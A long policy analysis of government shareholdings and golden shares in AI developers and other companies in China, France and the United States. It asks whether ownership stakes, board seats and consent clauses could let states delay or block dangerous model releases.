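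The case for restraint has also been weaker for Mistral than for the leading developers. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Mistral's models were not competitive with the best American ones, or even with some Chinese ones. Withholding a model does little good when people can already download a more capable one. The case will become stronger if French support brings Mistral to the frontier, but the ministries and armed forces that rely on its open models would then have to do without any that the government asked it to withhold.

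## China's 1% shares and state funds in AI companies

A golden share in Mistral is still only a French parliamentary recommendation. Chinese state bodies have held golden shares, known in China as special management shares, in technology companies for years, usually 1% of a single subsidiary. The United States government acquired a comparable veto over U.S. Steel in 2025. Chinese cities, state-owned companies and a national fund have also invested tens of billions of yuan in the companies that train the country's AI models.

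The special shares began as a 2013 proposal by the Communist Party's leadership for important state-owned media groups, to let outsiders invest while the state kept control of what the groups published. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state bodies to demand at least a 1% stake, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times article in the NZ Herald. In 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, extended the system to online news providers. Sayari (2026), which sells data on corporate ownership, says that at large technology companies these shares can also bring control over major investments and even a veto.

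### ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent

ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin, and develops the Doubao AI models. Yang and Goh (2021) reported that in April 2021 a state-owned company registered a 1% stake in Beijing ByteDance Technology, a subsidiary that holds some of the licences for Douyin and the news app Toutiao. The stake came with one of the three seats on the subsidiary's board, according to BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board* (2021). Alibaba develops the Qwen models, and state bodies later took similar stakes in two of its units, according to business records cited in Sawt Beirut and Inquirer's *China acquires 'golden shares' in two Alibaba units*.

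| Subsidiary | Holder of the 1% | Date | State's director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing ByteDance Technology (now Beijing Douyin Information Service) | A company belonging to the CAC's investment fund, the state broadcaster and the city of Beijing's investment arm | April 2021 | Wu Shugang |
| Youku Film and Television (Alibaba) | A vehicle of the state-owned Zhejiang Media Group | September 2022 | Jin Jun |
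| Guangzhou Lujiao (Alibaba) | A company under the CAC's investment fund | December 2022 or January 2023 | Zhou Mo |

The state's stake in a ByteDance subsidiary cost 2 million yuan, according to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. That price would value the whole subsidiary at 200 million yuan, or about $31 million, at a time when investors valued ByteDance at well over $100 billion. The price makes sense only if the state was paying for a board seat.

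The director's powers there are less clear. Wu has a say over business strategy, according to a Financial Times report cited in The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans*. But unless the subsidiary's charter gives him a veto, the other two directors can outvote him. The Financial Times's sources said that the CAC wanted tighter control over content on Alibaba's video site Youku and its browser UCWeb. The newspaper added that the government's rights in many of these deals were unclear. In January 2023 the details of a golden share in Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, were still under discussion. Sayari now lists Tencent alongside ByteDance and Alibaba as a major case.

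A share in a subsidiary gives its holder rights only in that subsidiary. Euronews (2021) reported that the ByteDance deal gave the state no stake in TikTok because of the group's complex corporate structure. Likewise, Wu has no formal vote on an AI model that another ByteDance company trains and releases. The CAC reportedly took its Alibaba share to control a video site and a browser, but Alibaba developed Qwen in its cloud business.

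### The power to refuse a release

Chinese regulators can stop a release without owning shares in the developer. Since August 2023, companies have had to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before offering the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this covers every major chatbot. The developer tests its model and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with a description of its training data and a list of blocked keywords. Officials also test the model themselves, and the CAC's national office makes the final decision. Although this is legally a filing, the company cannot launch the service until the regulator accepts it.

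The procedure affects when models come out. Baidu, China's largest search company, showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on August 31, when the CAC cleared a first group of services. By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted 302 services. An employee of one AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company failed on its first attempt, for reasons that were not very clear, and that the whole process took months.

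The filing rule exempts models that a company uses only for research or inside its own business. It also does not clearly apply to developers that publish open weights on foreign websites, which is how Chinese developers release many of their best models.

The state can also put pressure on AI companies without owning shares in them. Data laws from 2021 let regulators restrict what companies collect and what they send abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The Communist Party's constitution requires a party branch in any company with at least three party members, which gives the party a channel to managers.

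### What a seat on the board adds

The state could shut down a ByteDance product long before it had a director there. In April 2018 the media regulator ordered the company to close Neihan Duanzi, a popular joke app, and ByteDance complied. The special share does not seem to have spared ByteDance any scrutiny. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance was going through the CAC's model review, as were Alibaba and the start-up Moonshot AI. The regulator is not known to hold a special share in Moonshot.

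A director may still be useful to the regulator because he hears of plans earlier. Companies file with the CAC when a model is nearly finished, but a board may discuss budgets and products months before. The director can object at that stage, which costs the company less than a refusal after training and spares officials a public confrontation. This works only if the company brings its AI plans to the board of the subsidiary where the director sits. Officials could probably get some of the same information anyway by calling the chief executive.

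The company gets to keep its licences. TikTok has said the 1% stake was a condition for the news licence that Douyin and Toutiao need. The timing fits this explanation, because the two sides reportedly agreed on the stake in late 2019, a year before the regulatory campaign against technology companies began. Oster and Osawa also described the deal as part of a wider effort to oversee news and social media. Accepting a state director also shows loyalty, and an executive might hope for gentler treatment in return, though this is hard to prove.

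There is no public evidence that Wu, Jin or Zhou has changed an AI model's tests or release date. If one of them did press for a delay, the state entity holding the related 1% stake would lose almost nothing. The ByteDance stake cost only 2 million yuan, so its holder has no financial reason to oppose caution. The Chinese state bodies that finance AI developers have more money at stake.

### Five cities invest in Zhipu

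Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu AI in Beijing in 2019. The company develops the GLM family of models, and it raised 3 billion yuan from state investors in five cities in the first seven months of 2025, according to DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO*. The sums in the table come from Global Neighbours' *China’s Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* and ThePrint's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu raises $257 million in state-backed funding spree*.

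| City | Month in 2025 | Million yuan | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou | March | 1,000 (with other investors) | Better models, with an emphasis on serving firms in the region |
| Zhuhai | March | 500 | Development of the GLM models |
| Chengdu | March | 300 | A first major AI model for Sichuan province |
| Beijing | April | 200 | – |
| Shanghai | July | 1,000 | AI infrastructure in the city |

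The cities wanted local benefits. Verdict reported that Zhipu promised to focus on companies in Zhejiang province, where Hangzhou is, and in the wider Yangtze River Delta. As part of Shanghai's investment, Zhipu agreed to build new AI infrastructure there with local partners, according to Zhang (2025). These commitments suggest that state investors can influence where a developer works and whom it serves, but no city announced a condition about testing or releasing models.

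Zhipu needed the 3 billion yuan, which was almost ten times its 2024 revenue of 312.4 million yuan. But the five cities were competing with one another to attract an AI company, so Zhipu could have done without any one of them more easily than without all five. Support from large technology companies and local government funds also helped Zhipu win contracts from state-owned enterprises, according to The Edge Singapore.

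Zhipu's listing in Hong Kong in January 2026 probably ended any special rights that the cities had negotiated, because the exchange generally requires early investors to give up vetoes and board nominations when a company lists. Zhipu stated in its draft prospectus, which HKEX published, that its products had not required any regulatory approval. The CAC had cleared Zhipu's chatbot in August 2023, but that clearance was most likely a filing in legal terms, not an approval.

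The city governments that invested in Zhipu now have a lot to lose. The company was worth a little over 20 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) before Shanghai invested, according to Caixin Global (2025), and the South China Morning Post had also reported that Beijing and Shenzhen government funds were among the shareholders. By June 2026 its market value was $95 billion (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). If the cities kept their shares, a 10% fall from that level would cost them more than they had paid, even allowing for later share issues. A Beijing company files its models first with the city's cyberspace office, so one part of the city's administration reviews a product that another part profits from.

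Moonshot, which Jiang valued at $30 billion that month, is still private and does not have to publish a comparable list of its shareholders' stakes and rights.

### DeepSeek takes state money without giving up votes

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou developer whose low-cost models surprised Silicon Valley in early 2025, long relied on funding from its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. It first raised outside money in June 2026 and did so again in October. The company has not announced the terms or amounts, so the figures come from the press and business records. A luggage maker's stock-exchange filing provided one of the few firm prices, valuing DeepSeek at about 351 billion yuan in the first round, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*.

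| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, billion yuan | about 51 | 105.5 |
| Valuation, billion yuan | 350 to 400 | 615.5 |
| Part that came from state investors | 2% | 27% |
| National AI fund's investment, billion yuan | about 1 | 1 |

The figures for the state's share of each round come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as summarised in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) on the financial site 东方财富网. Liang himself put about 20 billion yuan into the first round, which many had expected the state's semiconductor fund to lead. Jiang's sources said he did this to keep directing the company.

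Outside investors in DeepSeek's first round had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, accept a five-year lock-up and give up their votes. The only exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which invested directly, kept its votes and could sell at any time, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. Reuters, whose report the newspaper carried, could not immediately verify this.

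The fund has little voting power. Its first billion bought roughly a quarter of 1% of DeepSeek, and even if its second billion also carried votes, it would have no more than 0.4%. The direct holding may matter more for the access to information it gives the fund. Under Chinese company law, a shareholder in a limited company can read its board resolutions and financial reports, but investors in a separate partnership have no such right at the company. The fund could therefore learn about a major plan that DeepSeek's board approved, though board resolutions would not normally include a model's test results.

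In the second round, state-owned companies invested far more than the national fund but got fewer rights. China Mobile and the brokerage Citic Securities each took about 7.7% of the investors' partnership, based on records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). That is about 8 billion yuan each, eight times the fund's investment. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reported that these investors have no votes either. A company that Liang controls manages the partnership while owning only 0.0001% of it, which in effect gives him a golden share.

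Some state investors stayed out because they would not join this structure, according to the Chinese-language newspaper 世界新聞網 in *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. It adds that investors received limited information and had almost no room to negotiate, since demand exceeded the shares on offer. This demand let DeepSeek set the terms, as it did for Anthropic. Across both rounds, the state investors put in about 29.5 billion yuan for nearly 5% of the company, and hardly any of them have a vote. A 10% fall in DeepSeek's value would cost them about 3 billion yuan on paper.

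Officials had more effect on a DeepSeek release before the state owned any of the company. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, the Chinese technology group, instead of Nvidia's. The newspaper's sources said persistent technical problems with the Huawei chips were the main reason the model missed its planned May launch. If they were right, the delay was an unintended result of industrial policy and had nothing to do with safety.

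### Political content and dangerous capabilities

The CAC's assessment mainly tests what a model says. A 2024 technical document, since replaced by a national standard, set the pass marks. Testers drew at least 1,000 questions covering 31 risks, from incitement to overthrow the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy, and at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. They also drew at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 285 of the first set and no more than 15 of the second.

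| Test | Minimum number of questions | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers across the 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 900 acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 285 refused |
| Questions to answer | 300 | At most 15 refused |

A model can pass all three tests and still be able to plan a cyberattack. The same document told developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or could help make malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it set no pass mark for these dangers. The special shares have a similar emphasis on content, since the only right the 2016 guidance names besides the stake and the board seat is the right to review content.

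Chinese state institutions have worked on dangerous AI capabilities through measures that did not depend on state shareholdings. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk management framework for frontier models in 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation. The laboratory also tested leading models for risks such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The national AI Safety Governance Framework, which officials updated in September 2025, covers misuse for weapons and loss of human control, but it is guidance without penalties. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance close to the industry ministry. The commitments included testing their models with simulated attacks.

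Zhipu is the best test of whether a state investor cares about such risks. Like Mistral, it missed the February 2025 deadline for the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. The five cities bought their shares over the next five months. They asked for regional customers and local infrastructure, but none is known to have asked for the framework.

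## Washington's shares in Intel and veto over U.S. Steel

Neither U.S. Steel nor Intel develops frontier AI, but the US government's deals with them show how differently it can design its ownership of a company. In the summer of 2025 it obtained a single special share in U.S. Steel. The share has no financial value, but a cabinet member's threat to use it seems to have kept a plant running. About ten weeks later, the government obtained almost a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. That stake is worth tens of billions of dollars but gives the government almost no say in the company.

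### Intel

According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), which includes the full contract, the government pays $8.87 billion for up to 433.3 million new shares. Washington had already promised Intel this money as grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip-making, but the new contract made Intel give shares in return. About $5.7 billion of the money was for factories and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the government. The 158.7 million shares for Secure Enclave stay in escrow, without votes, until the government pays that part. At the closing on August 27, the Commerce Department received only 274.6 million voting shares, roughly 6% of the company.

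Intel described the stake as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The department must vote for every nominee and proposal that Intel's board recommends and against everything else. It may vote freely if a proposal would breach the agreement, make it much harder for Intel to comply with it, or end or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government.

This duty strengthens Intel's management against the other shareholders. If the government holds 9.9% and every share votes, opponents of the board need about 55.5% of the remaining votes to win. If Washington held shares in an AI developer on the same terms, it would have to vote against a shareholder's request for more safety testing whenever the board opposed it, as boards usually do.

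One term does penalise Intel if it gives up majority control of its foundry business, the part that makes chips. The government holds a five-year warrant, a right to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's stake in that business falls below 51%. By autumn 2026 the government's existing stake in Intel was worth roughly $41 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal survey carried by Mint. If that figure covers all 433.3 million shares, each was worth about $95. Intel can still sell the factories, but at that share price, using the warrant would bring the government a gain of about $18 billion at the other shareholders' expense.

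In other respects, Washington had more power over Intel as a grant-maker than it has as a shareholder. Intel reported that under the deal it no longer has to reach project milestones before receiving money, share some of the projects' cash flow with the government, or meet workforce requirements beyond those in the law. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the loss of worker protections, according to SAN. Some conditions remain, including limits on expanding production in certain countries. If Washington similarly swapped an AI developer's grant for shares, it could give up the grant's safety conditions and get no say over safety as a shareholder.

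Neither Intel's filings on the deal nor these press accounts mention a decision that Intel changed for its new shareholder. The clearest sign of government influence came days before the deal, when President Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. According to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Trump later said that he had suggested the 10% stake to Tan and that Tan had agreed. Political pressure may have helped Washington obtain the shares, but there is no sign that owning them has since increased that pressure.

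### U.S. Steel

Washington got its share in U.S. Steel because Japan's Nippon Steel needed permission to buy the company. The Biden administration had blocked the sale. Trump's June 2025 order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel*, kept the ban in place unless the companies signed a national security agreement with the government. The companies completed the $14 billion deal on June 18 and issued the government one Class G preferred share, known as a golden share. The law firm Cravath cited media reports that the share confers no economic benefit and that the government cannot sell it.

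U.S. Steel's charter lists ten kinds of decision that need Washington's written consent. Any such act without consent is void from the start. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* quotes the list. U.S. Steel needs consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, to cut or delay promised investments, to buy an American competitor or to lower base salaries before June 2030. It may not close, idle or sell its Granite City plant in Illinois before June 18, 2027, or its other plants before June 18, 2035, though the charter allows "Temporary Idling". It also needs consent to charge less than 85% of a published steel price index, averaged over six months.

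While Trump is president, he or a person he names gives or refuses consent. Under later presidents, the Treasury and Commerce departments do so together. The government can also appoint one "independent" director, who evidently need not be independent of the government. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) chose David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to serve only while he remains a government employee.

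| | Intel | U.S. Steel |
|---|---|---|
| What the government holds | Up to 9.9% of the ordinary shares, plus a warrant | One special share |
| What it gave in return | $8.87 billion, previously promised as grants | Permission for the takeover |
| Value in autumn 2026 | About $41 billion | None |
| Decisions it can veto | None | Ten listed kinds |
| Seat on the board | None | One |
| Who uses the rights | Commerce Department | Trump or his designee, later two departments |

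The veto comes from the list in the charter, and Washington could have obtained much of it without owning a stake. David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official who worked on foreign investment reviews, told S&P Global (2025) that the arrangement resembled in many ways what CFIUS often does. CFIUS's usual conditions include keeping operations in the United States and having a government-approved director on the board.

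### Granite City

The government first tested the golden share within three months. Early in September 2025, U.S. Steel told the 800 workers at Granite City that operations would stop in November but that it would keep paying them. The plant had made no steel since 2023 and was processing slabs from elsewhere. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called U.S. Steel's chief executive, Dave Burritt, and told him that he would not allow the shutdown and that Trump would use the golden share, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025). On September 19 the company said it would keep supplying the plant with slabs "indefinitely".

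The White House confirmed three days later that it had blocked the plan by threatening to invoke the golden share, according to Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision to Stop Processing* (2025). U.S. Steel declined to discuss this. On the four questions, Washington had the right to refuse the idling of the plant, threatened to use it, and got a reversal within days. Nikki Budzinski, who represents the area in Congress, also claimed credit, writing that the company had given way "after we put the pressure on", as TTNews reported. The steelworkers' union had accused the company of trying to evade its commitments. Lutnick's department also handles steel tariffs, so Burritt had reason to listen to him even without the golden share. But the call, the explicit threat and the quick reversal make this the clearest case so far of a state's share changing a company's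 decision.

The episode left the limits of the veto untested. U.S. Steel might have argued that it was only idling the plant temporarily, but no court had to rule on that. The government's director played no part, because Trump did not appoint him until November. The government also risked no money, since U.S. Steel pays to keep the plant open. Washington's stake in Intel, by contrast, peaked at $61 billion and then lost about $20 billion in value in a few weeks of autumn 2026. An official who wanted Intel to delay a profitable product would have to consider such losses.

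### A consent clause for an AI model

Suppose that Washington obtained a golden share in a frontier developer and wanted it to cover releases. A hypothetical clause, modelled on U.S. Steel's charter, could read:

> The Company shall not release a Covered Model without the prior written consent of the Secretary of Commerce, and any release without that consent is void. A Covered Model is one that breaks into a defended test network without human help in at least 10% of trials. Releasing a model means letting anyone outside the Company use it or obtain its weights.

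The clause specifies a number but not who runs the trials. A developer that runs them itself also chooses how many there are and which tools the model gets. Suppose a test has 50 trials and the model's true success rate is 10%. In 43% of such tests, the model will succeed fewer than five times by chance. If the developer runs three tests and reports only the lowest score, it has an 82% chance of getting under the threshold. U.S. Steel's price clause avoids this problem because an outside publisher calculates the index. A clause for an AI developer would need to require an outside evaluator, or at least require the developer to report every test. A government evaluator needs early access to the model and staff who can get the best performance out of it, and its officials may come under pressure to find the result a minister prefers.

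The charter passages that Techdirt quotes also set no deadline for the president's answer, so U.S. Steel has to wait until he responds. The lack of a deadline mattered little at Granite City, where the company announced its plan two months ahead. But an AI developer that expects a model to earn $1 billion a month would lose about $33 million for each day it waited, and an official could use the delay to ask for an unrelated favour.

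Treating silence as consent after 30 days would remove that temptation, but an understaffed agency might then approve dangerous models by default. A fairer rule would start the 30 days only when the agency has all the test results, and allow one extension with written reasons. The clause also needs an exception for minor updates, since developers revise their models often. Declaring a release void would achieve little once people had downloaded the weights, so the state would need to hear of a planned release early enough to seek a court order against it.

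The definition of release leaves out models that only the company's own staff use, as does China's filing rule. Thieves may still target such a model, and it may speed up the company's AI research. OpenAI's framework already requires safeguards for Critical models during development. The clause could require consent before staff use a Covered Model outside a closed test environment. The developer would have to be free to test inside that environment, because only testing can show whether a model meets the threshold.

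Internal use of a model would also be much harder to police than a steel plant. U.S. Steel had to tell 800 workers about its plan, whereas only a few dozen engineers might know about a new model. The government would need a right to receive test results or a director who sees them, and its contract with Intel provides neither. As at ByteDance, a director appointed by the state would help only with plans that managers brought to the board, and only if the director's duty of confidentiality allowed them to be reported.

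Even a well-drafted clause would bind only one company, and blocking a release would protect hardly anyone if a rival released an equally capable model. The existing vetoes in U.S. Steel's charter also mostly prevent cutbacks and delays, such as closing plants, cutting pay or postponing investments. An administration that wanted faster AI development could use similar vetoes to stop a developer from postponing a data centre or withdrawing a model.

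Washington would also need something to offer in return. Nippon Steel accepted the golden share to get its takeover approved, but a developer that raises money from American investors needs no such approval. The same problem affects the 2026 proposals for public stakes in AI developers.

### The federal portfolio and its legal basis

By late 2026 Washington had acquired many more stakes, in chipmakers, mining companies and quantum-computing firms. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, counted 41 companies, according to CBS News. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 deals. The numbers differ partly because Cato counted companies while the Journal counted announcements. The Journal also included warrants that the government may never convert into shares, and agreements that had not closed, including most of the quantum deals. Cato's count includes U.S. Steel, although the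 government's golden share in the company has no monetary value.

Estimates of the government's total commitments differ widely. In February 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, estimated them at about $10 billion, most of it for Intel. The Journal later cited a total of around $30 billion from the Council on Foreign Relations. New deals explain part of the increase, including a $1 billion commitment to IBM. Many deals also combine shares with loans and supply agreements, so the larger total may include money that bought no shares. Neither figure gives the portfolio's current value, since the Intel stake alone was worth more than either.

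Critics dispute whether the administration had the authority to buy the stakes. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that it had acted without approval from Congress, whereas Congress had authorised the bank rescues of 2008. Lutnick argued that taxpayers should get shares in return for the money promised under the CHIPS Act, SAN reported. Congress approved that money as subsidies, and it is still untested whether the Commerce Department could demand shares in return. Intel warned investors that Congress, the courts or the executive branch could later find all or part of the deal unauthorised or void. The golden share has a firmer legal basis, because CFIUS has the power to set conditions on foreign takeovers.

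DeHaven expects the Democrats, who won control of Congress in the November midterms, to investigate the stakes in 2027. Some Democrats have complained that nothing prevents the government's ownership from influencing permits and other regulatory decisions. The conflict of interest would be larger if the government owned a stake in Nvidia, because the Commerce Department licenses the company's chip exports. Trump said he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia, though he worried about legal issues such as insider trading.

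## The 2026 plans for public ownership of OpenAI and its rivals

The US government has no grant or takeover approval to offer OpenAI or Anthropic in exchange for shares, so the 2026 plans depend on developers donating shares or Congress taking them.

| | OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | 5% of OpenAI | President Trump's idea | Senator Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2026 | July 2026 | June to October 2026 | June 2026 |
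| Size | Not stated | 5%, with matching stakes from rivals | Not stated | 50% of every large AI company |
| Holder | A national fund | The US government | Possibly a government-run fund | A federal trust fund |
| Votes | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | Half of each class of shares |
| Board seats | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | As many as the shares allow |
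| Legal route | Left open, with some money from AI companies | Donation | Undecided | A tax paid in new shares |
| Status | Policy proposal | Reported talks, no known deal | "I might" | In committee |

### Donated shares

OpenAI published its plan on April 6 in a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. It proposes a public wealth fund in which every citizen would have a stake. AI companies would supply part of the starting capital, and the fund would invest in a wide range of AI firms and other businesses, according to Corsummit's *OpenAI proposes robot taxes, wealth fund, four-day work week*. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the paper a starting point. The paper deals with dangerous models separately from the fund, through measures such as plans for containing AI systems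 that escape control. A fund spread over so many companies would probably own too little of any one developer to affect its releases.

Altman raised the idea of government stakes with the Trump administration in early 2025, according to a person who spoke to Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary for *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies*. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). The reported plan relied on rivals giving matching stakes. Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

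In November, investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). At that valuation, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If the government paid out 5% of the stake's value each year, each person would get about $9.

A donated stake would give Washington no financial leverage, because the government would not be supplying money it could later withhold. OpenAI might gain more from the gift than the government would. Officials were already scrutinising AI companies over the misuse of advanced models when the talks became public, and owning 5% of OpenAI would give the government a reason to treat the company leniently.

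It is also unclear how the government could keep the shares. No legal mechanism for such stakes existed in June 2026, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). Trump had ordered officials in February 2025 to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but they had not set one up by then (*Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies*, Beecher Local, 2026). Under an older law, the Treasury can accept donated securities but must sell them and use the proceeds to reduce the national debt. A permanent fund that paid dividends to citizens would probably need a new law.

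### What Trump has said

On June 5, 2026, reporters aboard Air Force One asked Trump whether the government might take stakes in AI companies. He pointed to Intel, saying he had made the country $50 billion on it, according to a transcript from Senate Democrats, *President Trump Speaks to Reporters on Board Air Force One*. He said he had already spoken to AI companies about giving the public a share and planned to discuss it with their executives.

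In an interview with TIME magazine on September 28, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading developers. When asked why the government did not take shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that," as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. He added that he made such deals for the country and not for himself, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

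In these remarks, Trump presented the stakes as a way to make money for the public and did not connect them to testing or releases. In the TIME interview, he also repeated his opposition to AI regulation but threatened to penalize companies if their AI agents broke into government systems.

### The Sanders bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wants the public to have votes as well as money. On June 18, he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), S. 4825, in the U.S. Senate. The bill had no listed cosponsors at the time, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. An August copy of BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) showed no movement beyond committee. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but the bill lapses when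 the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it.

The U.S. Senate text of the bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. Its definition of AI includes data centres, chips, advanced robotics and models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Each company would issue new shares to a federal fund until the fund held half of every class. Whenever the company later issued more shares, the fund would get an equal number free, so only the private owners would be diluted. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from AI within 90 days.

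Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. If half of the companies is worth that much, together they are worth $14 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic were worth about $1.8 trillion combined by their latest funding rounds at the time, or 13% of that total, so most of the fund's value would have to come from other companies, such as chipmakers and cloud providers.

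Seven commissioners would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would nominate four from lists by the Senate majority leader and three from lists by the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. At most four could belong to the same party. One commissioner would need experience with AI systems, and another would represent public safety or national security.

The commission would use its votes to place representatives on each company's board. These representatives would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Unlike any other investor's nominees, they could put those goals ahead of the shareholders' returns without being liable for it.

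Sanders's office promised that the commission would "block decisions that hurt the American people". The commission could do so only where its votes or its representatives gave it the power, because the bill, unlike U.S. Steel's charter, does not list decisions that need government consent.

### Half of a company's votes

At a company with one class of shares, the fund could probably do much more than block decisions, because it would vote all of its shares while some private shareholders never vote. If 80% of the private shares took part, the fund would cast 50 of every 90 votes, or 56%. Under ordinary voting rules, it could elect every director, and those directors could delay a model and dismiss a chief executive who refused.

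At Anthropic, the founders' Class F share keeps 50.1% of the general votes no matter how many Class A shares the company issues, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If the bill left this arrangement in place, the fund's half of Class A would give it about 25% of the general votes, so the founders could outvote it.

But the fund is supposed to get half of every class of shares, regardless of the company's charter, so Anthropic would have to create a second Class F share and a second Class T share. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board through the existing Class T share.

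| If the new special shares... | Fund's votes from Class A | Fund's votes from Class F | Total on general matters | Votes on the board's majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry no votes | 24.95% | 0% | 24.95% | None |
| carry half of their class's votes | 24.95% | 25.05% | 50% | Half |

The bill overrides charter rules that would stop Anthropic from issuing these shares but does not specify their voting power. A court might have to decide whether the fund could use them as the founders and the Trust use theirs. Even if it could, the fund could not replace the board's majority on its own with half of the Class T votes. The Trust could refuse to support the fund's candidates, and under Delaware law the sitting directors generally stay until someone replaces them.

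### Half the seats on a board

When Sanders announced the plan in early June, it included "equal board representation", according to The Deep Dive's *Sanders Bill Would Force AI Companies to Hand 50% of Their Equity*. The bill instead called for as many board seats as the fund's shares could secure, which might be more or less than half.

If the public's directors held exactly half the seats, they could block only decisions that need the board's approval. Suppose they hold five of ten seats and a motion needs six votes. They can stop a budget, a share issue or a data-centre contract that needs board approval. They can't stop a release that the chief executive may approve alone, as under OpenAI's current procedure, because reversing it also takes six votes.

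The five public directors could ask for a rule that every model with dangerous capabilities needs the board's approval, so that a tied vote would count as a refusal. But adopting the rule would also take six votes, so they would have to persuade another director, perhaps by holding up the budget. Equal seats would therefore give the public more influence over a developer's money than over its releases, at least until the board changed its procedure.

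### Is ownership a good way to make AI safer?

Sanders argues that the American people must have the ability to slow AI down because it threatens their jobs, privacy and mental health. The argument is even stronger for catastrophic risks, whose victims would mostly own no shares in the developer. But it supports public authority over releases, which a government can have without owning shares. Aviation regulators, for example, can ground an unsafe aircraft without owning part of its manufacturer.

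Sanders's bill would have to pass the same Congress that supporters might fault for being slow to pass rules for AI. A lawmaker willing to take half of every large AI company should also be willing to require safety tests.

Supporters can also argue that shareholder votes would give the public influence over decisions that rules don't cover. A law has to describe a danger in advance, whereas directors can respond to an unexpected test result the day they learn of it. In CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, Sanders says that public control of voting shares would let Americans prevent harmful AI developments. The directors' ability to respond quickly is an advantage if the fund has a majority of them and they hear of a release in time.

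The drawback is that the representatives would have five goals and no rule for choosing between them. One might delay a dangerous model to protect public safety, another might delay a harmless one to protect jobs, and a third might rush a model out to keep the company solvent. Developers could not know in advance which test results would satisfy the representatives. Anthropic's directors can already put safety ahead of profit, and the company warns investors that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Public directors would make the most difference at companies whose boards are less willing to put safety first.

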